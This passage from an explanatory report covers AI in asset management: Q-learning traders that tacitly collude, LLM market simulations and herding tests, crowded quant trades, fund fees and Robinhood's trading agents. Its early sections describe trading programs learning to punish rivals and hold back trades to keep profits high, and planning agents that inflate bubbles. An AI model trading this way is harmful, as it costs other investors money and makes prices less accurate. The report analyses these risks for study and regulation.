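- A market maker sees the combined orders of the informed and noise traders, but not who placed them, and sets the price.

The market maker aims to avoid a large inventory and keep the price close to the true value. It gives more weight to inventory when there are many inattentive investors, and concentrates on working out the true value from the orders it receives when there are few.

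Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of the last price, the last true value, the current true value and 15 possible order sizes, or 46,500 entries in all. An entry, Q, estimates how much profit an order of that size will bring now and later. After each trade the program updates one entry:

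new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next period)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, set at 0.01, and ρ is the weight on future profit, set at 0.95. The programs choose orders at random at first, then increasingly pick the order with the highest Q. They can't communicate or see each other's orders. Each experiment had 1,000 separate sessions, and a session ended only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. That took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

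The researchers measured collusion by

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the programs' average profit, π_N is what they would earn by competing, and π_M is what they would earn as a single firm. Competition therefore scores 0 and a perfect cartel scores 1.

### How the programs learned to hold back

With many inattentive investors and little noise, Δ averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The programs had learned to use the last price as a signal. If the price had moved only moderately toward the true value, both traded cautiously again. If it had moved a long way, usually because someone had traded heavily, both traded heavily in the next period and earned less. A program that traded heavily while the other was cautious therefore earned more in that period but less afterward.

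Dou and colleagues confirmed this by forcing one program to place a larger order for a single period. It made more money at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. A random outside order had the same effect if it was large enough. An order of 0.25% of a program's usual size caused no reaction, while orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% caused reactions of similar size. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' tables, Δ fell to zero, which is strong evidence that this punishment sustained the extra profit.

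With a lot of noise, the last price reveals little about what the other program did, so punishment can't work. When the researchers forced one program to trade more, its rival did not react at all. The programs still earned more than competition would allow, this time because both made the same error. A large order loses a lot of money if noise traders happen to trade in the same direction. The program then gives that order a very low Q and rarely tries it again, so the low Q is rarely corrected. If a large order does unusually well, the program keeps using it until its inflated Q comes down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and both programs end up too cautious.

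The same error appeared whenever there were few inattentive investors, even with little noise. In those markets, the market maker watches orders so closely that informed traders have to be careful not to reveal what they know, and prices carry too little information for punishment to work. The table shows average profits and losses per period in three simulations.

| Market | Source of restraint | Each program's profit | Other traders' losses |
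|---|---|---|---|
| Many inattentive investors, little noise | Punishment | 54 | Inattentive investors: 108 |
| Many inattentive investors, much noise | Learning error | 54 | Inattentive investors: 88; noise traders: 20 |
| Few inattentive investors | Learning error | 0.54 | Noise traders: 1.08 |

The units are arbitrary, and the profits in the last row are small because orders move the price much more in that market.

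Both kinds of restraint made prices less accurate and made it harder to trade without moving them. In the first market, the model's formulas imply that a Δ of 0.75 leaves the price about 58% of the way to the true value, compared with 67% under competition, so the remaining error is a quarter larger. Collusion generally weakened as Dou and colleagues added informed traders, so the result is most worrying in markets where only a few firms have the relevant information.

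### Could this happen in real markets?

The experiment concerns how a firm trades once it has a good forecast. It does not show that AI can forecast prices, because the programs knew the true value exactly. Firms are starting to use reinforcement learning for this kind of trading. Dou and colleagues note, for example, that US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on it.

Learning in a live market would be far too slow. At one trade per second, around the clock, 20 million periods would take almost eight months and 50 billion would take about 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first, which avoids the delay. But a program that learned to cooperate with a copy of itself might not cooperate with a rival's program that learned in a different simulator. The simulated market also never changed, while real traders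 come and go and revise their systems. The programs still colluded under many different settings, including a version in which the market maker was a learning program too.

In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) argues that the findings should carry over well to real markets because programs, unlike human volunteers, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. This answers one common objection to experiments well, but it doesn't show that the laboratory resembles the market. Goldstein also acknowledges that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody has been able to look for this behavior in trading records.

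The word "collusion" is also in dispute. Brown (*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, 2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behavior: the traders earn more than competition would allow, and each could gain briefly at the others' expense by trading more. They concede that the learning error might not count as collusion under the definition in earlier work on pricing algorithms. Brown has a fair point about the word, especially for the learning error. But profits are still higher and prices less accurate whatever the behavior is called, and the competitive benchmark already allows for traders' ordinary caution about moving the price.

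The dispute matters to regulators because they usually look for messages or other evidence of intent. According to the newsletter The Deep View, FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, invited the researchers to present their findings.

Related experiments have had similar results. In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong trained competing market makers with a more powerful kind of reinforcement learning, and the gap between their buying and selling prices stayed above the competitive level. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave their programs the ability to plan ahead. When good news arrived, the programs bought together, drove the price above the true value and then sold to investors who were following the trend. This behavior would be more dangerous than restrained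 trading because it creates bubbles and crashes, but the evidence has the same limits when applied to real markets.

### Simulated markets of language-model traders

Language-model agents get their behavior mostly from their training and instructions. They don't usually learn through millions of trades, so researchers have built separate simulations to study them.

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, ran a market for 15 rounds with eight traders, all using GPT-4o. The share they traded had an expected dividend of $1.40 per round, and cash earned 5% per round, so the share was worth $1.40 ÷ 0.05 = $28. Lopez-Lira told two traders to be optimistic, two to act as market makers and two to speculate, and gave the other two a basic investor's instructions.

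When trading began at $14, the price rose toward $28, but when it began at $56, the price stayed well above $28 until the end. Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents corrected underpricing better than overpricing, but the experiment's design probably contributed to the difference. The traders could not sell short, so those who thought the share was too expensive could sell only what they owned. The market also had two optimists and no pessimists. A sample prompt elsewhere in the paper comes from a market that opened at $56 and traded at $28 one round later, so the result may depend on the mix of traders or on chance.

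The agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost money. The same model could act as a value investor or a trend follower, depending on a sentence or two in its instructions. Agents that share a model therefore won't necessarily make the same trades, but Lopez-Lira warns that many agents with similar models and similar instructions could destabilize a market without coordinating.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) put language models through a classic experiment in which human volunteers tend to create bubbles even though they know the asset's true value. Some of the markets contained 20 copies of one model with the same instructions, according to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025). The models did not reliably produce large bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's. This uniformity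 did little harm here because the true value was known and the models mostly got it right. If they had all made the same error, few traders would have taken the other side.

Small changes to a shared model can also affect a whole market. Vidler describes a simulation in which all trading stopped after the language model was made slightly averse to trading. Some developers avoid such uniformity by assigning agents different roles. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) includes a comparison market with 500 language-model traders, where 150 look at valuations, 150 follow trends and 200 respond to order flow and trading volume. The variety in such a market comes largely from its designers, so it can't show how varied agents would be if thousands of users set them up independently.

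### Do language models follow the herd?

Investors herd when they ignore their own information and copy others. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd more or less than people. They repeated a 2009 experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the professionals with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

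In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability. Participants trade one at a time. Each can see all earlier trades and receives a private signal, white or blue, that is right 70% of the time. White suggests the asset is worth 100, and blue suggests 0. Before seeing the signal, each participant says what they would do for each color, which shows whether the signal affects their decision.

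In the basic version, the price adjusts after every trade to reflect what the trade reveals, so participants should always follow their own signal. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In a second version, there may be no news about the asset, and the price moves more slowly. The models followed their signal 97% of the time and the professionals 51%. The models made the same trade regardless of their signal in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. The models did this only when trading against the crowd.

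Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", but it was not always the most profitable choice. In the second version, herding would have been better in more than a third of the models' decisions, but they never herded. Their written explanations show that they often calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone and ignored what others' trades revealed. In one case, the price had fallen to 15.52 after four participants sold. A model with a blue signal decided to buy because it calculated a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100. Combining the signal with the information in the price gives a value of only about 7, so the model should have sold.

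After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, the models sometimes ignored their own signals but still tended not to herd. The models all did well when green stood for good news and red for bad, but gave very few rational answers when the researchers swapped the colors.

These results suggest that language models could reduce bubbles that arise from people copying one another. They are much weaker evidence about crowding, because the experiment gave each trader a separate signal. In a real market, copies of a model that read the same news story would all receive the same signal. Each could ignore the others' trades and still make the same trade. Hansen and Lee make this distinction and leave the effects of widespread reliance on similar models to other research. The four models tested are also much older than those of late 2026.

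### Crowded trades in 2007 and 2026

Funds can crowd into the same trades without using language models or even machine learning. In the week of August 6, 2007, many quantitative funds that had earned steady returns for years lost large amounts, although the S&P 500 ended the week slightly higher. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost about 30% and needed $3 billion of new capital.

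The funds did not disclose their trades, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* by simulating a simple strategy. It bought stocks that had just done badly and sold short those that had just done well. The strategy lost 6.9% from Tuesday to Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. Borrowing would have multiplied the losses, and a fund that closed its positions on Thursday would have missed the recovery. Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash, and that the price changes forced others with similar portfolios to sell too. The rapid recovery supports this explanation, since bad news about the companies would probably have lowered prices for longer.

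A milder reversal hit crowded technology positions in the summer of 2026. Systematic managers' gain for the year fell from 14.4% on June 22 to 10.8% by early July, according to a Goldman Sachs note summarized in Finimize's *AI Trade Unwind Hands Quant Funds Their Worst Run Since August* (2026). That is a loss of about 3% from their June 22 level. Sharp swings in chipmaker shares, which many of the funds held, caused much of the loss.

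Rules that limit risk can add to the selling. Many systematic funds aim for constant volatility, so the amount they hold is

position = target volatility ÷ market volatility

If volatility rises from 20% to 30%, every fund with this rule has to sell a third of its position, even if its forecasts have not changed. Discretionary managers also cut their positions in July, and hedge-fund borrowing fell to its lowest level in a year. The episode is therefore evidence that both people and programs had crowded into AI companies' shares, and it does not show that AI traders all think alike.

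Regulators have warned that AI could make such episodes worse. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, listed market correlation among its main concerns in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) because many firms may come to rely on the same models and data. The International Monetary Fund's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical active exchange-traded stock funds took more than a year. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading programs might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

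These are mostly warnings about what could happen. The IMF's turnover figure shows that some AI funds trade quickly, but not that they trade in the same direction. AI-driven hedge funds still manage only a small share of the industry's money.

### Why AI funds can differ while AI agents move together

Meng and Chen found that AI-driven funds' returns move together less than other funds' returns, which is the best evidence against the fear that AI traders will all use the same strategies. Yet nearly half of the active language-model accounts on DXRG's first platform once bought the same token within an hour. Both findings can be true because they concern very different kinds of AI.

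A specialized fund usually trains its own model on data it chooses, for particular markets and holding periods. One fund might trade wheat futures over several weeks while another trades Japanese shares over several hours, so their errors have little in common even if both use neural networks. The DXRG accounts shared one language model and a short list of tokens, and their users' different instructions did not make them independent.

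The difference has a large effect on prices. If n traders place orders of typical size 1, and the correlation between any two traders' orders is ρ, their combined order has a typical size of

√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

For 100 traders, that is about 17 when ρ is 0.02 and 78 when ρ is 0.6. The more similar traders therefore put 4.5 times as much pressure on the price, even though the number of traders and the amount each trades are the same. A market can produce accurate prices even when its individual traders forecast poorly, provided their errors cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the errors of agents with the same underlying model may not cancel out.

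A low average correlation is also only partly reassuring, because it mostly reflects ordinary months. Quantitative funds with separately built models still lost money at the same time in August 2007. Specialized funds may become more alike if they use the same few language models to read company reports. Many funds could then make the same mistake about the same filing on the same day, and investors would have had little warning from the past correlation of the funds' returns.

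## What would this mean for competition with traditional funds?

Because competition among AI traders shrinks their profits, better forecasts would not automatically make fund investors richer. The gains could go to the first firms to use the forecasts, to the owners of exclusive data and computing power, to the companies that supply the AI models, or to savers through lower fees. They could also disappear from fund returns as prices adjust.

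### How a copied advantage becomes a loss

Suppose a fund's AI system beats the index by 1.5% a year before fees, and the fund charges 1%. Its investors then beat the index by 0.5% a year. If rivals build similar systems and competition halves the fund's advantage, the fund beats the index by only 0.75% before fees, and its investors trail the index by 0.25% a year. The table shows the yearly amounts for a $10 billion fund.

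| | Before rivals copy | After rivals copy |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage before fees | $150 million | $75 million |
| Manager's fee | $100 million | $100 million |
| Investors' net gain | $50 million | −$25 million |

The manager earns as much as before if clients stay. A fee of 0.75% would bring investors level with the index, but only a fee of 0.25% would restore their original gain. In Berk and Green's model, clients would withdraw money until the smaller fund's advantage covered its fee again. Real clients would struggle to notice a shortfall of 0.25% a year. If the fund's return typically differs from the index's by 4 percentage points a year, it would take about 1,000 years to establish the shortfall at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

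Some of the missing $75 million goes to rival funds. The rest stays with the people the funds trade against, who get better prices when several funds compete for the same shares.

The first adopter keeps its lead longer if its system is hard to copy. If rivals can rent the same language model, the lead may be short. Exclusive data can protect it for longer, but a fund that doesn't own the data may have to pay the seller most of the gain. If exclusive rights to a data set would earn any of several funds $10 million a year, the seller can have them bid the price up to nearly that amount.

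Model suppliers have less bargaining power when several offer similar models. They generally charge by use, so a forecast costs about the same whether a fund manages $10 million or $10 billion. If data and computing cost $1 million a year, that is 10% of the smaller fund's assets and 0.01% of the larger one's. Most of the gain from a rented model should therefore go to firms that can apply it to a lot of money, up to the strategy's capacity.

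### What cheaper research does to managers' profits

*Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025) models a market with two kinds of manager. "Experts", who represent discretionary managers, each have a fixed level of skill. "Data miners", who represent quantitative funds, search for patterns that predict an asset's value. Each search costs money and produces a predictor of random quality. A data miner keeps searching until it finds a predictor that is good enough, then trades on it.

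Cheaper computing lowers the cost of each round, so data miners hold out for better predictors, and investors move money to them from the weaker experts. The average forecast improves, but prices also become more accurate, which leaves less profit in any given forecast. In the working paper that Dugast and Foucault released in 2023, the average manager's trading profit is proportional to

x / (1 + x²)

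where x is the average precision of managers' forecasts divided by the precision at which profits peak. When x rises from 0.5 to 1, profits rise by 25%. When it doubles again to 2, profits fall back to where they started, and at 4 they are less than half of their peak. Better technology can therefore help managers as a group for a while and then hurt them. Dugast and Foucault knew of no study that had followed this pattern over the long run, so it is unclear which side of the peak real markets are on.

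In the model, data miners are interchangeable, so competition holds their fees down to the minimum they would work for. Good experts are scarce and can charge more. As searching gets cheaper, experts have to cut their fees because their clients have a relatively better alternative. But clients don't necessarily end up richer, because more accurate prices shrink the trading profits they share with managers.

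New data, such as satellite images, can affect competition differently from cheaper computing. At first it encourages data miners to search harder. Eventually the best predictors become so good that the funds that find them trade heavily and use up much of the profit. Other data miners then settle for worse predictors, and some money returns to the experts.

The prediction about data miners' fees depends on the assumption that all data miners are alike. A firm with exclusive data or much more computing power is more like a scarce expert and can charge higher fees, as Medallion does. Dugast and Foucault also assume that investors can see how skilled each expert is. Real investors can't, so fees probably adjust much more slowly than in the model.

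Theories differ on whether cheap research always makes prices more accurate. *Data abundance and asset price informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018) presents an earlier model in which rough forecasts become available before precise ones. When rough forecasts become cheap, prices react to them first, which leaves less profit for careful research. Fewer investors then pay for it, and prices can become less accurate. Language models that summarize company reports in seconds could similarly reduce the profit available to analysts who spend months studying a company.

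Farboodi and Veldkamp (2020), in *Long-Run Growth of Financial Data Technology*, were less pessimistic. In their model, better technology leads traders to spend less effort studying companies and more studying other investors' orders, but both kinds of research continue in the long run. They wrote in an earlier abstract that this shift does not make prices less informative. If they are right, careful company research will keep some value, and some of the gains will go to market makers and exchanges that have good data on orders.

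### Fees and flows

*2026 US Fund Fee Study* (Evens and McCann, 2026) found that US fund investors paid an average of 0.32% a year in fees in 2025, down from 0.80% in 2006. Weighted by assets, active funds charged 0.57% and passive funds 0.10%, so the average dollar in an active fund has to earn almost half a percentage point more before fees to match the return on a dollar in a passive fund. Savers can also buy simple quantitative strategies at low cost through "strategic-beta" funds, which follow set rules that favor traits such as low valuations and charged an average of 0.16%.

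AI does not seem to have caused this decline. The Investment Company Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* puts the average fee of equity mutual funds at 0.83% in 2010, 0.50% in 2020 and 0.40% in 2025. Fees fell by about 5% a year in the 2010s and have fallen slightly more slowly since. Evens and McCann attribute the long-term decline to cost-conscious investors, competition among fund companies and changes in how people pay for advice.

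Investors are still moving from active to index funds, at least for shares. The table shows assets and net flows for US mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), from the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026).

| June 2026 | Active funds | Index funds |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $18.8 trillion | $21.9 trillion |
| Equity fund flows | −$36.5 billion | +$79.7 billion |
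| Bond fund flows | +$36.0 billion | +$40.2 billion |

The month's outflow was about 0.3% of the assets in active equity funds. Fund companies in this market compete for a nearly fixed pool of money. *October Fund Flows Suggest Many Investors Were Spooked* (Carter, 2026) reports that US equity funds together hold $20 trillion in assets but took in only $54 billion in the year to October.

Active management is also moving into ETFs, which on average charge about half as much as mutual funds. Active ETFs held a record $2.59 trillion worldwide at the end of July (Randall, 2026, *Active ETF assets hit record $2.59 trillion in July*). Meanwhile, UK investors withdrew more from passive equity funds in October than they put in, for the first time since August 2023 (Investment Week, 2026, *Passive equity funds see first net outflows in three years in October*).

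The Investment Company Institute does not count quantitative funds separately. Abis (cited by Dugast and Foucault) found that quantitative funds grew from 7% of active US funds in 2000 to 21% in 2017. Their recent growth in China has been much faster. But most of the money leaving active equity funds could be going to index funds without AI playing any part.

There is even less data on staffing. US mutual funds name their portfolio managers in public filings but don't have to say how many analysts support them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether AI is replacing analysts. Replacing a research team that costs $5 million a year would save a $10 billion fund 0.05% of its assets a year, about a tenth of the fee gap between active and passive funds.

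### Trading agents for ordinary customers

In September 2026 Robinhood, an American brokerage with about 29 million customers, announced that it would build trading agents into its app. A customer chooses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford shares (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A planned feature called Loops will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. Each agent can spend only the money in its own account, and customers must approve every trade unless they turn that setting off.

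Roberts reported that all customers would have access that week, but Robinhood (2026) said only that the agents were "coming soon" to eligible US customers. Customers with technical skills have been able to connect their own agents since May, and more than 150,000 of them, about 0.5% of all customers, had opened accounts to do so. Those agents used Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. The number of trades is probably much smaller, because the tools also supply market data, although Roberts describes all these uses as transactions. Robinhood's announcement doesn't include performance figures for the accounts.

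Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, says the company is offering "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms." If cheap AI does let small investors and firms compete on equal terms, customers with agents should close much of the gap between their returns and those of professionals after costs, and small firms should win business from large ones. If scale, execution, data and trust matter more than access to AI, large firms should get most of the benefit from AI, and most retail agents should earn less than an index fund.

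Robinhood's optional data services cost $5 to $30 a month, which takes a larger share of a small account than a large one. A $10 monthly subscription costs 2.4% of a $5,000 account each year and 0.12% of a $100,000 account, before any charge for using the AI model. Every other subscriber can get the same data, so it is unlikely to provide a lasting advantage.

Small investors have one advantage over large funds, since their orders barely move prices. A forecast about a tiny company might be worth $500 a year to someone with $5,000 and almost nothing to a fund with $10 billion. Cheap AI could help individuals find such opportunities, although rival agents using the same models may find them too.

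The evidence so far favors large firms. Sheng and colleagues found that only large, old and active hedge fund companies gained from generative AI. Most user-configured agents on DXRG's platforms lost money. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026) argues that most people who trade individual stocks already lose money or underperform. An agent might help them by enforcing limits, or hurt them by making it easier to trade often.

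Large firms also attract more of investors' money, but for reasons that may have little to do with AI. *Investors Have Poured a Record $2.24 Trillion Into ETFs This Year* (Mauck, 2026) reports that three companies collected nearly half of the money put into ETFs worldwide by late October. Mauck describes them as running essentially the same idea, so their success is better evidence that size helps firms sell funds than that it helps them forecast. Robinhood could provide much better evidence on whether agents improve returns by publishing the after-cost returns of every agent account, including closed ones, alongside those of similar customers without agents.

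### What managers sell besides alpha

Many clients pay for services that have little to do with beating the market, such as advice about how much to save, how much risk to take and when to retire. Savers used to pay for much of this advice through fund fees, but they increasingly pay advisers directly. Evens and McCann report that funds with built-in charges for advice have had net withdrawals for 16 years in a row. An adviser who charges 1% a year costs ten times as much as the average passive fund, so cheap AI advice could save people more than a cheaper fund could.

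AI can already explain a pension or compare two mortgages, but a good adviser also notices what a client has left out and may talk them out of selling in a crash. Many younger people never use an adviser, and without AI they may get no advice. Almazora (2026), in *Fund ownership hits record 80 million US households, ICI finds*, reports that younger savers tend to buy funds through 401(k) workplace retirement plans instead of through advisers.

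Tax management is easier to automate. In tax-loss harvesting, an investor sells a holding that has fallen, uses the loss to reduce taxes and buys something similar but not identical. Ordinary software can do this by following rules. In September 2026, investors withdrew $11 billion from municipal bond mutual funds and put nearly $14 billion into similar ETFs. *Investors Fled US Equity Funds in September* (Bullard, 2026) links the switch to tax-loss harvesting.

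An AI agent that trades often can also create a large tax bill. If an agent earns 9% in a year, all from short-term gains taxed at 35%, the investor keeps 5.85%. An index fund that earns 8% leaves the investor with 6.8% after a 15% tax on long-term gains, and the investor can delay that tax by not selling. These capital gains taxes don't apply inside a 401(k).

Pension funds and insurers need their assets to match what they owe. Suppose a pension fund has $1 billion in assets and owes benefits worth $1 billion today. If interest rates fall by one percentage point, the benefits might rise in value by 15% and the assets by only 5%, leaving a shortfall of $100 million. That equals the gain from ten years of 1% alpha. Software has long done the calculations for matching assets to benefits, and AI may improve the forecasts behind them. But trustees still have to decide how much risk pensioners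 and employers should bear.

Managers also sell access to investments that don't trade on an exchange, such as stakes in private companies. AI can help evaluate these, but getting into a deal often depends on relationships, reputation and the ability to commit a large sum. Finally, institutions want someone who can explain a loss and whom they can dismiss or sue, and while an AI system can produce an explanation, it can't compensate a client.

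### Who is responsible when software decides

Investment firms keep their legal duties when they use AI. In the United States, an investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to act in clients' best interest and disclose conflicts of interest, whether a person or a program picks the investments. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, similarly said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions made with AI.

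Regulators have enforced these duties against quantitative managers for years. In 2011, the SEC charged AXA Rosenberg with hiding a coding error that had disabled part of its model's risk controls. The firm repaid clients $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty. In 2025, Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties after the SEC found that the firm had known for years about weaknesses in its controls over who could change its models. In both cases, the SEC objected to how the firm handled the problem. An adviser can lose clients' money on a bad forecast without breaking the law if it took reasonable care and told them the truth.

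A firm will find it harder to show reasonable care if it relies on a language model, because the model's answers to the same question can vary from day to day and can change when its supplier updates it. The firm should test each new version, record the data and instructions behind every trade, and make sure someone can stop the model. If the model fails, the firm may recover some money from the supplier, depending on their contract, but it is still responsible to its clients.

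Responsibility is less clear when a retail customer uses an agent. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and compares their suggestions and actions to what a customer might get from the internet or a friend. That position is reasonable when a customer tells an agent to buy $200 of Ford shares, since the customer made the decision, but less convincing when the customer has turned off approvals and asked the agent to find and make trades overnight. The agent then chooses the investments, and Robinhood supplies the agent, handles the orders and earns revenue from trading.
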